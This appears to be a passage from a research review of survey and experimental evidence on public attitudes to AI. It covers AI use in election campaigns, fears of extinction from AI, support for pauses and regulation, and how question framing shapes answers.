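| Deception | Messages to journalists from invented supporters | 5.23 | 69% | 64% | 34% |
| Outreach | Adverts tailored to each person | 5.01 | 64% | 58% | 39% |
| Outreach | Emails and call scripts tailored to each person | 5.00 | 61% | 59% | 32% |
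| Outreach | Testing messages on simulated focus groups | 4.97 | 61% | 55% | 36% |
| Outreach | Finding likely donors | 4.87 | 58% | 55% | 39% |
| Outreach | Predicting which voters will respond | 4.78 | 56% | 56% | 34% |
| Operations | Lifelike digital characters that talk to people | 5.24 | 68% | 64% | 36% |
| Operations | Writing emails, speeches and policy papers | 5.08 | 63% | 55% | 30% |
| Operations | Funny pictures of the campaign's own candidate | 4.76 | 56% | 57% | 40% |
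| Operations | Transcribing meetings and speeches | 4.66 | 54% | 53% | 33% |
| Operations | Planning door-to-door visits | 4.52 | 50% | 48% | 42% |

Average worry was above the midpoint for every use, even for planning which doors volunteers should knock on. Deceptive uses worried people most, about half a point more than the other two groups of uses, but worry levels overlapped between groups. For example, digital characters that talk to people, which the researchers counted as campaign operations, caused as much worry as fake messages to journalists. Respondents may have suspected that voters would mistake the characters for real people.

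The survey had no version in which humans did the same work, so it can't show how much of the worry is about AI. Messages from invented supporters would probably bother people even if humans wrote them. But worry about transcription is hard to explain by anything other than AI.

People who saw more risk in AI generally also worried more about its use in campaigns. Each extra point of agreement with the three risk statements, on jobs, military escalation and the threat to humanity, went with 0.51 points more worry about a campaign use. That is about the same as the difference in worry between deception and outreach, although none of the three statements mentions elections. Each extra point of perceived benefit went with only 0.16 points less worry.

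The pattern was reversed for voter involvement, where expectations rose by 0.52 points with each point of perceived benefit and fell by only 0.07 with each point of perceived risk. People who hoped AI would bring economic growth or better government also tended to hope it would increase voter involvement, but they were not much less worried than others about its effect on campaigns.

### What people imagine when they know nothing

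In June 2024, Jungherr and colleagues tested whether learning about these uses changes people's views. They recruited 1,985 Americans through Prolific and randomly divided them into four groups of about 500. One group read nothing. The others read a short text stating that candidates from all parties use AI, followed by one kind of example:

- The operations text described AI writing emails and speeches and saving money, especially for poorer campaigns.
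- The outreach text described messages that match each voter's interests, such as news about schools for a young parent.
- The deception text described invented videos of opponents making controversial statements or behaving badly.

The means in this table are calculated from the published regression estimates, which adjust for gender and education. Every row except the last uses a scale from 1 to 7.

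| View | No text | Operations | Outreach | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in campaigns worries me | 4.96 | 4.35 | 4.41 | 5.70 |
| Using AI is not how campaigns should act | 5.17 | 4.41 | 4.20 | 5.82 |
| AI can involve more voters | 3.80 | 4.01 | 4.74 | 4.09 |
| Elections are fair | 3.77 | 3.79 | 3.75 | 3.67 |
| There should be stricter rules for AI in elections | 4.90 | 4.39 | 4.37 | 5.51 |
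| AI is weakening our control over our lives and decisions | 4.35 | 4.52 | 4.43 | 4.63 |
| Powerful AI should be stopped for now (share answering yes) | 29% | 32% | 31% | 38% |

People who read about routine uses were clearly less worried than people who read nothing. Without any information, many people seem to imagine something worse than speechwriting or targeted emails. News coverage may be one reason. The researchers found that 64 per cent of 3,333 news articles about AI in American elections discussed deception, while only 9 per cent discussed campaign operations or outreach. A poll that asks about "AI in elections" without examples is probably largely measuring what people think of deepfakes.

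The deception text also slightly raised respondents' expectation that AI would involve more voters, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The text had described the fake videos as captivating and popular with people whom parties struggle to reach, and respondents may have believed that description.

Ratings of the parties did not change detectably, but the text accused every party, so it gave nobody a reason to switch between them.

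### Why didn't the parties lose support?

For the third study, Jungherr and colleagues recruited 4,451 people through Prolific in late June 2024, with almost equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Within each group, some read that Democratic candidates were making fake videos of their opponents, some read the same about Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing.

The table shows how answers changed compared with the people who read nothing. The first two changes are on 7-point scales.

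| Respondents | Party accused | "Not how campaigns should act" | Rating of the accused party | Support for stopping AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Democratic | +0.56 | −0.12 | +7 points |
| Democrats | Republican | +0.84 | −0.08 | +12 points |
| Independents | Democratic | +0.50 | −0.09 | +3 points |
| Independents | Republican | +0.62 | +0.11 | +4 points |
| Republicans | Democratic | +0.54 | −0.02 | +5 points |
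| Republicans | Republican | +0.23 | +0.14 | 0 points |

Disapproval of AI in campaigns rose in all six cases, but none of the changes in the accused party's rating was large enough to rule out chance. The researchers also tested whether the sample might have been too small to reveal a real penalty, and could rule out a fall of more than about 0.3 points. (One table in their appendix lists a fall of 0.19 in Republicans' rating of the Democrats after the text accusing Democrats. The detailed regression results put that fall after the text accusing Republicans.)

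Jungherr and colleagues attribute the lack of a penalty mainly to partisan loyalty, which leads people to excuse their own side. Both Democrats and Republicans disapproved less when the text accused their own party. But loyalty can't explain why independents and opponents didn't rate the accused party lower either.

Opponents may have had little room to lower their opinion of the party, since Democrats who read nothing already rated the Republican Party at about 2 out of 7. The news may also have surprised few people, because all three groups tended to agree that campaigns often resort to illegal activities. The text also named no candidate, and a voter who keeps the same opinion of a party might still abandon a politician who faked a video, especially in a primary, where doing so doesn't help the other side. The experiment therefore shows that a brief report of deception doesn't damage a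 party's image, but it doesn't show whether deception loses votes.

If voters don't punish deception, the law becomes more important, but its effect is uncertain too. According to R Street Institute's *AI and elections*, a federal court struck down California's 2024 ban on deceptive deepfakes for violating free speech. Other states more often require a notice that election material was made with AI. Most of these laws are too new for anyone to measure whether they deter campaigns.

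### From elections to AI as a whole

The deception text was only about campaign videos, but support for halting powerful AI was nine points higher among its readers than among people who read nothing. Learning about a harm in one domain changed what some people wanted done about AI in every domain, which may help explain why answers about the five domains are so closely related. Someone who has just seen a report about a deepfake may also become warier of AI in hospitals and tax offices.

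The evidence for this is weaker than the nine points suggest. People who read the deception text felt less in control of their lives than people who read nothing, but not detectably less than people who read about routine uses. Reading anything about AI in campaigns may therefore have had some effect. Support for strict regulation of AI in general, measured with three statements, rose by 0.20 points, just too little to rule out chance.

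In the party experiment, support for a halt rose clearly only among Democrats, by about five points on average across all six cases. Republicans and independents were more supportive at the start, at 39 and 34 per cent against 28 per cent of Democrats, but their support could still have risen considerably.

The statement also called for a stop only "for the time being", so people who agreed with it did not necessarily want a permanent ban. The experiments show that reading about a harm in elections can affect the policies people want for AI in general. The researchers did not ask afterwards about unemployment, war or human survival, so it is unclear whether people also came to expect more harm in other domains. People answered minutes after reading, and the effect may fade.

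### Polls in 2024 and 2026

Americans were worried about false information about candidates in 2020, before chatbots became popular. Before the 2024 presidential election, 58 per cent expected AI tools to increase the spread of false information, 6 per cent expected them to reduce it, and about a third expected little difference, according to Barnabi in *Majority of Americans concerned about AI spreading false information in 2024 election*.

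In an Elon University poll, 78 per cent of respondents thought that abuses of AI would affect the outcome of the 2024 US election, as Fox Business reported in *Most Americans expect AI abuses to impact 2024 election*. Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI's influence on the election, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI*, which draws on a survey of 9,720 adults from late August and early September 2024.

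Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) found that 85 per cent of 1,591 adults thought AI-made political content was likely to spread misleading information about the midterms. The share was above 80 per cent among supporters of both parties and among independents. The overall figure is much higher than the 58 per cent from before the 2024 election, but the earlier question asked whether AI would make the problem worse. Marist asked only whether AI content would mislead, so a person who expects a few fake videos and no wider damage could say yes.

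In the same Marist survey, people most often named voter fraud as the biggest threat to safe and secure elections, at 33 per cent, up from 24 per cent in January 2020. The share naming misleading information fell from 35 to 26 per cent over the same period.

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, found more divided opinions on whether AI will make it harder to know which information about the government is true. Thirty-four per cent thought it would, 22 per cent thought it would make this easier, and 43 per cent expected no difference. But 58 per cent had little or no trust in AI-powered search results to report the outcome of the midterms accurately, about the same share as for President Trump (60 per cent).

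Only 30 per cent found it easy to know whether information about the midterms was true, down from 38 per cent for the 2024 election. AI is probably not the main reason. Deepfakes have little to do with how easy it is to get facts about registering to vote, yet the share who found that easy fell by just as much, from 71 to 63 per cent.

People elsewhere have similar fears. In the nine-country survey, respondents in every country agreed on average that AI will help parties manipulate voters. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) examines Hungary's 2026 campaign, which also featured deepfakes.

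### Are the fears exaggerated?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They answer three common claims.

The first claim is that AI will flood the internet with falsehoods. Simon and colleagues reply that falsehoods are already plentiful and easy to produce, yet the average user sees very few of them. The audience is mostly a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, who can already find all the misinformation they want. Attention is also limited, so producing more falsehoods doesn't mean that people will read more of them.

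There are also reasons to doubt another claim, that AI will make falsehoods more convincing. Photoshop has made realistic fakes possible for decades, and crude methods such as showing a real picture out of context often work well enough. AI can also improve reliable news, which people read far more of. To help misinformation more than reliable news overall, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news.

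The last claim is that AI will tailor falsehoods to each person. Simon and colleagues reply that reaching people costs more than writing the message, and that political advertising has small effects whether or not campaigns target it.

The argument about quantity seems strongest, at least for the wealthy democracies that most of the evidence comes from. Simon and colleagues accept that the effects could be worse elsewhere. But small average effects are less reassuring in elections than in most other settings, because a few thousand votes can decide a close race.

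The argument about tailoring has held up less well. In 2023, Simon and colleagues called it entirely speculative that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, and wrote that language models have no direct information about their users. Since then, far more people have begun to talk to chatbots. AP-NORC found that the share of Americans who use them for news rose from 6 to 11 per cent between 2024 and 2026. Because these people go to the chatbot themselves, the cost of reaching an audience matters less. So far, though, only 4 per cent of Americans turn first to a chatbot when they want to check news about the midterms, compared with 37 per cent who turn first to an internet search.

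There is also evidence that AI-written falsehoods influence people who do read them. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A warning beforehand made participants trust AI-generated information less in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting its content afterwards did. The widespread distrust of AI found in polls may therefore protect voters less than one might hope. But the experiments were not about elections, and participants had to read the article, so the results are not evidence against the point that most people rarely see such material.

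Records of the 2024 elections can't settle the dispute either. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combines two projects that tracked uses of generative AI in the 2024 elections around the world. Such projects collect cases that came to public attention, so they miss fakes that nobody recognized as fake. They also don't show whether the cases they list changed anyone's vote.

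The public and the sceptics disagree less than it seems. Simon and colleagues don't deny that AI content will mislead some people, and the answer given by 85 per cent in the Marist survey implies no more than that. But they would disagree with the 78 per cent who expected AI abuses to affect the outcome of the 2024 election. One reason they give for such fears is that people tend to think others are more gullible than themselves. The pollsters asked about the election as a whole, not the respondent's own vote, so this tendency would affect the answers.

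Sceptics also worry that alarm about AI could itself do harm. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the focus on AI distracts from more serious threats, such as voter suppression and attacks on the integrity of elections. Simon and colleagues warn that exaggerated fears could reduce trust in accurate news. The American experiments provide a limited test of a related worry, that reports of AI deception make people doubt elections themselves. Belief that elections are fair fell by about 0.2 points among Democrats who read about Republican deception and among independents who read about Democratic deception. In the other four cases, and in the experiment where people read about deception by all parties, any change was too small to distinguish from chance. Jungherr and colleagues caution that years of such reports could do more damage than a single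 text.

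## Do people see AI as a threat to humanity's survival or as a help against such threats?

Most Americans are concerned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but the share who think it will varies from poll to poll, and very few voters count AI among the most important political issues. Many people also expect AI to help against some great dangers, especially disease, but few surveys cover this.

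Pollsters can measure fear of extinction from AI in four ways. They can ask people whether AI could threaten humanity, how likely that is, or how AI ranks among other dangers, or they can see whether people mention AI without a prompt. Someone who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 5 per cent would agree that it could happen but call it unlikely. The same person might rank nuclear war as a greater danger and, if asked an open question about worries, might mention only rent. This person would count as worried in a poll that used only the first measure but not in one that used only the last.

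### AI among 15 global risks

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent five of 15 "global risks", which they defined as events that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents judged how likely each was to happen within ten years and how severe its effects would be.

People rated harm from AI and from synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) among the less likely and less severe risks. They expected harm from AI to be about as severe as a failure to address climate change, but less likely. They considered weapons of mass destruction the most severe risk, and rated natural disasters, cyber attacks and extreme weather high in both likelihood and severity. Nearly 1,000 experts in a World Economic Forum survey also rated harm from new technology as less likely and less severe than other risks, although their question combined AI with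 synthetic biology and geo-engineering.

Zhang and Dafoe offer two explanations for the low rating. The average American may not have seen AI as a serious global risk, or may have expected the danger to be more than ten years away.

### What people expected from high-level machine intelligence

Another part of the survey gives some support to the second explanation. Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", their term for machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent put the chance of such machines at 54 per cent by 2028 and 88 per cent by 2068.

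Respondents then rated how good or bad the overall long-run effect on humanity would be, supposing these machines could exist one day. Zhang and Dafoe found that 34 per cent expected harm, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Just over a quarter expected a good effect, including only 5 per cent who expected an extremely good one, and 18 per cent didn't know.

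AI researchers had answered a similar question in 2016, putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 9 per cent on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the public's 12 per cent, because the researchers gave a probability for every outcome, while the public picked a single one. If every researcher had seen a 9 per cent chance of extinction, none of them would have picked it as the outcome they expected. The 12 per cent therefore leaves out people like Greta, who take the danger seriously but expect things to turn out better. The researchers were also more hopeful, putting the chance of an extremely good outcome at 27 per cent on average.

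Thirty-one per cent of the public supported developing high-level machine intelligence and 27 per cent opposed it. Thirty-four per cent expected it to be harmful, so at least some of those who expected harm did not oppose developing it.

Zhang and Dafoe also try to combine the two sets of answers. If all global harm from AI came from high-level machine intelligence, then

chance of harm = chance of the machines × chance of harm if they exist

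The respondents' figures for the next ten years imply that the last term would be 80 per cent. This is hard to believe when only 34 per cent of the public expected the machines to be bad on balance. The assumption behind this calculation is probably wrong, because respondents who rated harm from AI may well have been thinking of job losses or surveillance, which don't require machines that outperform most people. The tendency to choose middling likelihoods would also have inflated the result.

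### How many people think AI will end humanity?

The newest polls followed a wave of warnings about AI. On 8 September 2026, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Three weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

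Other pollsters have asked whether AI *will* destroy humanity. In October 2025, 53 per cent of the 1,770 adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo News thought this somewhat or very likely, according to Android Central. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of the 3,008 registered voters in the magazine's own poll thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

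The lowest estimates come from *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities. Elsey and Moss surveyed 2,444 adults on Prolific in April 2023, used the answers to estimate each demographic group's views, and weighted the groups by their share of the population. They asked about extinction within 10 years and within 50.

The table lists these results alongside YouGov's own polls on concern and on the most likely causes of extinction, and The Argument's question on political priorities.

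| Measure | Question, in paraphrase | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| Possibility | Concerned about AI causing the end of the human race | YouGov, June 2025 | 43% |
| Likelihood | AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity | Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| Likelihood | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
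| Likelihood | Extinction from AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| Likelihood | The same within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| Rank | AI is one of up to three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| Rank | AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |
| Priority | AI is one of the two most important issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |

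Differences in time frame explain some of the spread in the likelihood figures. A YouGov poll from the same spring as Rethink Priorities' survey set no time limit, so respondents may have been thinking of the distant future. In that poll, 44 per cent called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely.

The answer options probably affect the results too. A person who sees a small but real chance of extinction could choose "slightly likely" in Rethink Priorities' survey and not be counted in the 22 per cent. YouGov offered fewer options, so the same person might settle for "somewhat likely" there and be counted in the 44 per cent. Respondents also answered in words rather than probabilities, and they may mean very different things by "likely".

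It is also unclear whether people who see AI as a threat fear the AI itself or the humans using it. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The risk statement in the five-domain battery is about unchecked AI, but some people who agree with it may be picturing a dictator or terrorist using AI.

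### Other dangers come first

People are much less likely to pick AI as a threat to humanity's survival when they have to compare it with other threats. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, respondents could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Fifty-five per cent picked nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change, 26 per cent a pandemic, 22 per cent an asteroid and 16 per cent AI. In Rethink Priorities' survey, where respondents had to pick just one cause, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and AI came last of the five specific threats.

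People can rank AI below other threats and still think it is dangerous. In a poll that accepts only one answer, someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI and an 11 per cent chance from nuclear war would name nuclear war, and the poll would not record their fear of AI.

A fully unprompted measure would be an open question about what could end humanity, with no list and no earlier mention of AI. The Argument's question on political priorities is only a rough substitute, because it is about issues in general and voters may have chosen from a list. A quarter of voters thought extinction from AI likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2 per cent thought it likely and also put AI in their top two. They are about a third of all voters who put AI in their top two, so most of those voters seem to have other reasons for doing so, such as jobs.

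Rethink Priorities asked how much people worry in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. Seventy-two per cent worried only a little or not at all. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry, and worry was more closely linked to this expectation than to a belief in extinction. This may be because losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction.

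### Pauses, regulation and superintelligence

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Rethink Priorities told respondents that some technology leaders had signed it and others disagreed. It estimated that 51 per cent of adults would support such a pause and 25 per cent would oppose it. YouGov, a commercial pollster, had found support of 58 to 61 per cent with three other wordings. Rethink Priorities published its results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers consider AI a grave danger, so it is reassuring that its estimates of both support and fear were lower than YouGov's.

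Regulation was more popular than a pause. Seventy per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21 per cent did not. But three months earlier, a Monmouth University poll with a very similar question had found only 55 per cent in favour and 41 per cent opposed.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a representative survey of American adults, to examine who wants such rules. They distinguished soft measures, such as slowing AI development, from strong ones, such as banning advanced AI systems. People who saw more risk in AI and people who trusted the government were more likely to support both kinds. People who trusted AI companies, or AI itself, were less likely to support restrictions.

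The link with trust in government makes sense, because rules depend on the body that enforces them. Fear of AI therefore won't automatically become support for regulation. A person who fears AI but thinks the government is incompetent or corrupt has reason to want rules but also to doubt that they would work. However, a single survey can't show whether fear and trust shape people's views on regulation.

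Advocacy groups have paid for some of the polls on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found in its own survey that nearly three-quarters of American adults support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds support an immediate pause until developers have proved the technology safe. Respondents most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how superhuman AI is developed, with the companies that build it in fourth place.

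Independent polls find that most people want slower AI development, but fewer want a full stop. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do, 47 per cent wanted them to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The combined 77 per cent is close to the Future of Life Institute's figure for slow development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

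The polls' different results on a pause may be due more to question format than to who funded them. The Future of Life Institute's two results add up to well over 100 per cent, so at least a third of its respondents must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause, whereas Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose one option. Many people who prefer a slowdown would probably also support a pause if it were the only proposal offered, as a majority did when YouGov asked in 2023.

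Even more people support the broad goal of keeping AI under human control. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure this. People can hold that view without supporting any particular policy, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

### Could AI help humanity survive?

Few surveys ask whether AI could protect humanity from other threats. The five-domain battery does, but its benefit statement names no particular threat.

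Android Central reports that 60 per cent of respondents to the Yahoo News poll thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will become advanced enough to help solve complex problems "like curing cancer and stopping climate change". Since 53 per cent thought AI likely to destroy humanity, at least 13 per cent must have thought both likely.

The question combines two very different problems, and answers to separate questions suggest that most of the optimism is about medicine. In Annenberg's survey from early 2026, 57 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries over the next ten years, and 16 per cent expected a negative one. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas where optimists outnumbered pessimists. When Annenberg asked about environmental protection and sustainability that summer, only 15 per cent were positive and 48 per cent were negative.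 Even among heavy users of AI, pessimists about the environment outnumbered optimists by more than two to one.

The pessimism about the environment may arise because people think first of the large amount of electricity data centres use, rather than of whether AI can design better batteries or forecast floods. In a poll described in EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, 72 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment. A person could expect AI to speed up clean energy research and still give a negative answer to Annenberg if they think the power stations will do more harm than the research does good.

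Survey questions about medical research are also only a rough measure of whether people think AI would help against pandemics. A cure for cancer would save millions of lives but would not protect humanity from extinction, and questions about medical discoveries don't cover the possibility that AI could help someone create a dangerous virus. Surveys that list AI and pandemics as separate dangers also overlook that AI could make a pandemic more or less likely.

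### Real concern or easy agreement?

Some of the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll probably really fear for humanity's survival, but more of them seem to have found it easy to agree that a new technology "could potentially" be dangerous.

Nearly half of the 73 per cent said they were "somewhat concerned". People can give that answer without a strong view, and general unease about technology may be enough to prompt it. In another YouGov survey, 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology" will end the human race, almost the same as the 43 per cent who had this concern about AI in June 2025. Some of the 41 per cent were surely thinking of AI, but others may have had nuclear weapons in mind, or nothing in particular.

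On the other hand, leading questions don't seem to have created the concern. When YouGov first asked about AI ending the human race in 2023, respondents had already read about profound risks in questions about an AI pause, and the wording assumed that AI could end humanity. YouGov then removed both problems and got almost identical results, with 18 per cent very concerned and 28 per cent somewhat concerned. The new version let people answer that AI ending the human race was impossible, and 10 per cent did.

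People also distinguish between threats and between time frames. In August 2025, 16 per cent picked AI as a likely cause of extinction, but only 3 per cent picked a zombie apocalypse and 2 per cent an alien invasion, which means few respondents were ticking boxes at random. In Rethink Priorities' survey, more than twice as many people thought extinction likely within 50 years as within 10. Those who thought it likely within 50 years were also more supportive of a pause, which would fit with sincere answers, though a general dislike of AI could explain both views.

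Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were misreporting their views. Some might not admit to fearing extinction because it sounds unhinged, while others might claim to fear it to avoid seeming naive. The survey therefore asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans think extinction within ten years is at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 per cent, slightly above the 9 per cent who said they thought so themselves. If people project their private views onto others, the true figure could be slightly higher than 9 per cent, but they may also have guessed badly. The guesses show no sign that people exaggerate their fear.

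AI's low political priority is weaker evidence that people aren't really concerned about it than it seems. People rarely choose candidates based on nuclear war either, although more of them see it as a likely cause of human extinction than any other danger. Voters also can't act on a concern about AI unless candidates differ on it, and few Americans in AP-NORC's October poll thought either major party was better at handling AI.

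## How much does the framing of a question change the balance?

Framing can move people's answers about AI by a few tenths of a point on a 7-point scale, which is perhaps half the gap between the highest and lowest risk ratings in the first German survey. But most framing experiments have measured perceived risk or beliefs about what AI is, so it is less clear how much framing changes the balance of risk and benefit.

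"Framing" can mean three different things:

- the domain, such as whether a question is about the economy or elections
- the wording of a statement within a domain, such as whether AI "will" or "could" threaten humanity
- the lead-in, meaning whatever respondents read beforehand, such as a definition of AI or a news story

Lead-ins are the easiest to test, because researchers can show a text to some people and not to others, as they did in the experiments on arms-race messages and deceptive campaigning. Researchers have also randomly assigned question wording, but mostly for questions that don't measure benefit and risk. The five-domain surveys did not randomly assign the domain.

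Changing the domain changes what the question is about, so a resulting difference in answers isn't strictly a framing effect. Somebody who expects AI to help the economy and harm elections should give different answers about the two. But the wording usually changes along with the domain, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### What do people picture when they hear "AI"?

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked about a quarter of their 2,000 respondents which of ten technologies use AI, without defining the term. The rest got the same question about "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", with the wording assigned at random. All ten technologies use AI or machine learning. The table shows the share of people who ticked each technology, for six of the ten.

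| Technology | "AI" | "Automation" | "Machine learning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants, such as Siri | 63% | 67% | 59% |
| Smart speakers | 55% | 61% | 47% |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36% | 44% | 35% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 45% | 33% |
| Film and book recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% |

The term people read made a clear difference for nine of the ten technologies, all but social robots, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, which corrects for the number of tests. One of the largest differences was for industrial robots, which were ticked by 68 per cent of people who read "robotics" but only 40 per cent of people who read "AI".

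Respondents asked about "AI" mostly picked machines that talk or move by themselves, including driverless cars and drones, and seldom picked software that works in the background. Some respondents were careless. Only 62 per cent of the "robotics" group ticked social robots, even though the answer contained the word "robots". But carelessness should have been about equally common in all four groups, so it can't explain the differences between them.

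This experiment did not measure benefit or risk. In their other test of terms, Zhang and Dafoe asked only whether the technology needs careful management, and using "AI" or "robots" made no detectable difference to the answers. More than eight in ten people agree that careful management is needed, so the question is a poor test of whether a word makes AI sound more dangerous.

Chatbots have probably changed what people picture since then. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, and others of search engines, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

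Their answers varied more with whether they had considered individuals or society. Among people who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62 per cent agreed that the benefits are greater and 10 per cent disagreed. Among the 36 per cent who had thought about effects on society, 31 per cent agreed and 39 per cent disagreed. Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers, but the survey can't show this. People who already disliked AI may have mentioned unemployment or surveillance when the interviewer asked them to explain their answers.

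The University of Wisconsin-Madison's survey of 2,519 Americans in the same month provides better evidence, because it used the same wording to ask about society and about the respondent personally. Forty-nine per cent chose one of the two highest of five answers for AI's risk to society, compared with 24 per cent for the risk to themselves. The shares for benefit were almost the same, at 26 per cent for society and 25 per cent for themselves.

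All five domains are about society, which may be one reason perceived risk exceeded perceived benefit in each of them in Germany in 2025. Questions about people's own work, health and shopping might have produced a more favourable balance.

### Definitions

Many researchers define AI before asking about it, but their definitions differ. In 2020, Calice and colleagues gave respondents a two-sentence definition with no examples. It described machines that work without explicit human instructions on tasks that normally require human intelligence. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's 2025 definition was much longer. It added that AI can replace humans for many tasks, and gave self-driving cars, face recognition and film recommendations as examples. Its last sentence mentioned medical research, the military, national security and law enforcement.

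Respondents who have just read about military and police uses may well answer more negatively than those who have read no examples. The share who saw a high risk to society was indeed higher in 2025 (49 per cent) than in 2020 (33 per cent). However, the 2020 question was about "democratic society", a different company recruited the respondents, and more than five years had passed.

The question about risk to "you personally" had the same wording in both years, and the share who saw a high risk hardly changed (23 per cent in 2020 and 24 per cent in 2025). If the longer definition had made AI sound more dangerous in every way, this share should have risen too. But someone who reads that armies and police forces use AI may see a danger to society and still feel personally safe, so the definition could explain part of the difference. Testing this would require giving each definition to a random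 half of the same sample.

The 2025 respondents also rated generative AI separately, after reading that it creates new content such as images, text or music. Forty per cent saw a high risk to society and 22 per cent a high benefit, both lower than for AI in general. People may expect a narrower technology to bring less risk and less benefit. But in the published tables, the two highest answers for AI in general are "mostly" and "very", while those for generative AI are "very" and "extremely". Some people could have avoided the top two answers for generative AI simply because the labels were stronger.

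### Do warnings of extinction distract people from other harms?

Some critics argue that talk of AI ending humanity distracts from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea with three experiments on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

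Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the three sets would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms and benefits, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

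The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
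| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect is about 0.4 points when the 5-point scale is converted to a 7-point scale. The result was less certain in June, when the same question used a 10-point scale and the rise of 0.31 points was too small to rule out chance after the correction.

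Six of the seven effects on immediate harm were positive, including a small one on a 10-point capability scale that the table leaves out. In February, a warning about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by nearly two thirds as much as it raised the rating for existential harm. These increases are the opposite of what we would see if such warnings distracted people from immediate harm. They fit the earlier evidence that people's answers about different risks partly reflect a general view of AI, and that reading about deceptive campaigning can raise support for halting powerful AI altogether.

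The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. A rough calculation from the June figures rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points among those participants. The May experiment included Britons and asked each person to rate one statement of each kind, whereas people in June rated all of them. Either difference might explain why the results differed. The evidence is therefore against a strong or consistent distraction effect, but a small one is still possible under some conditions.

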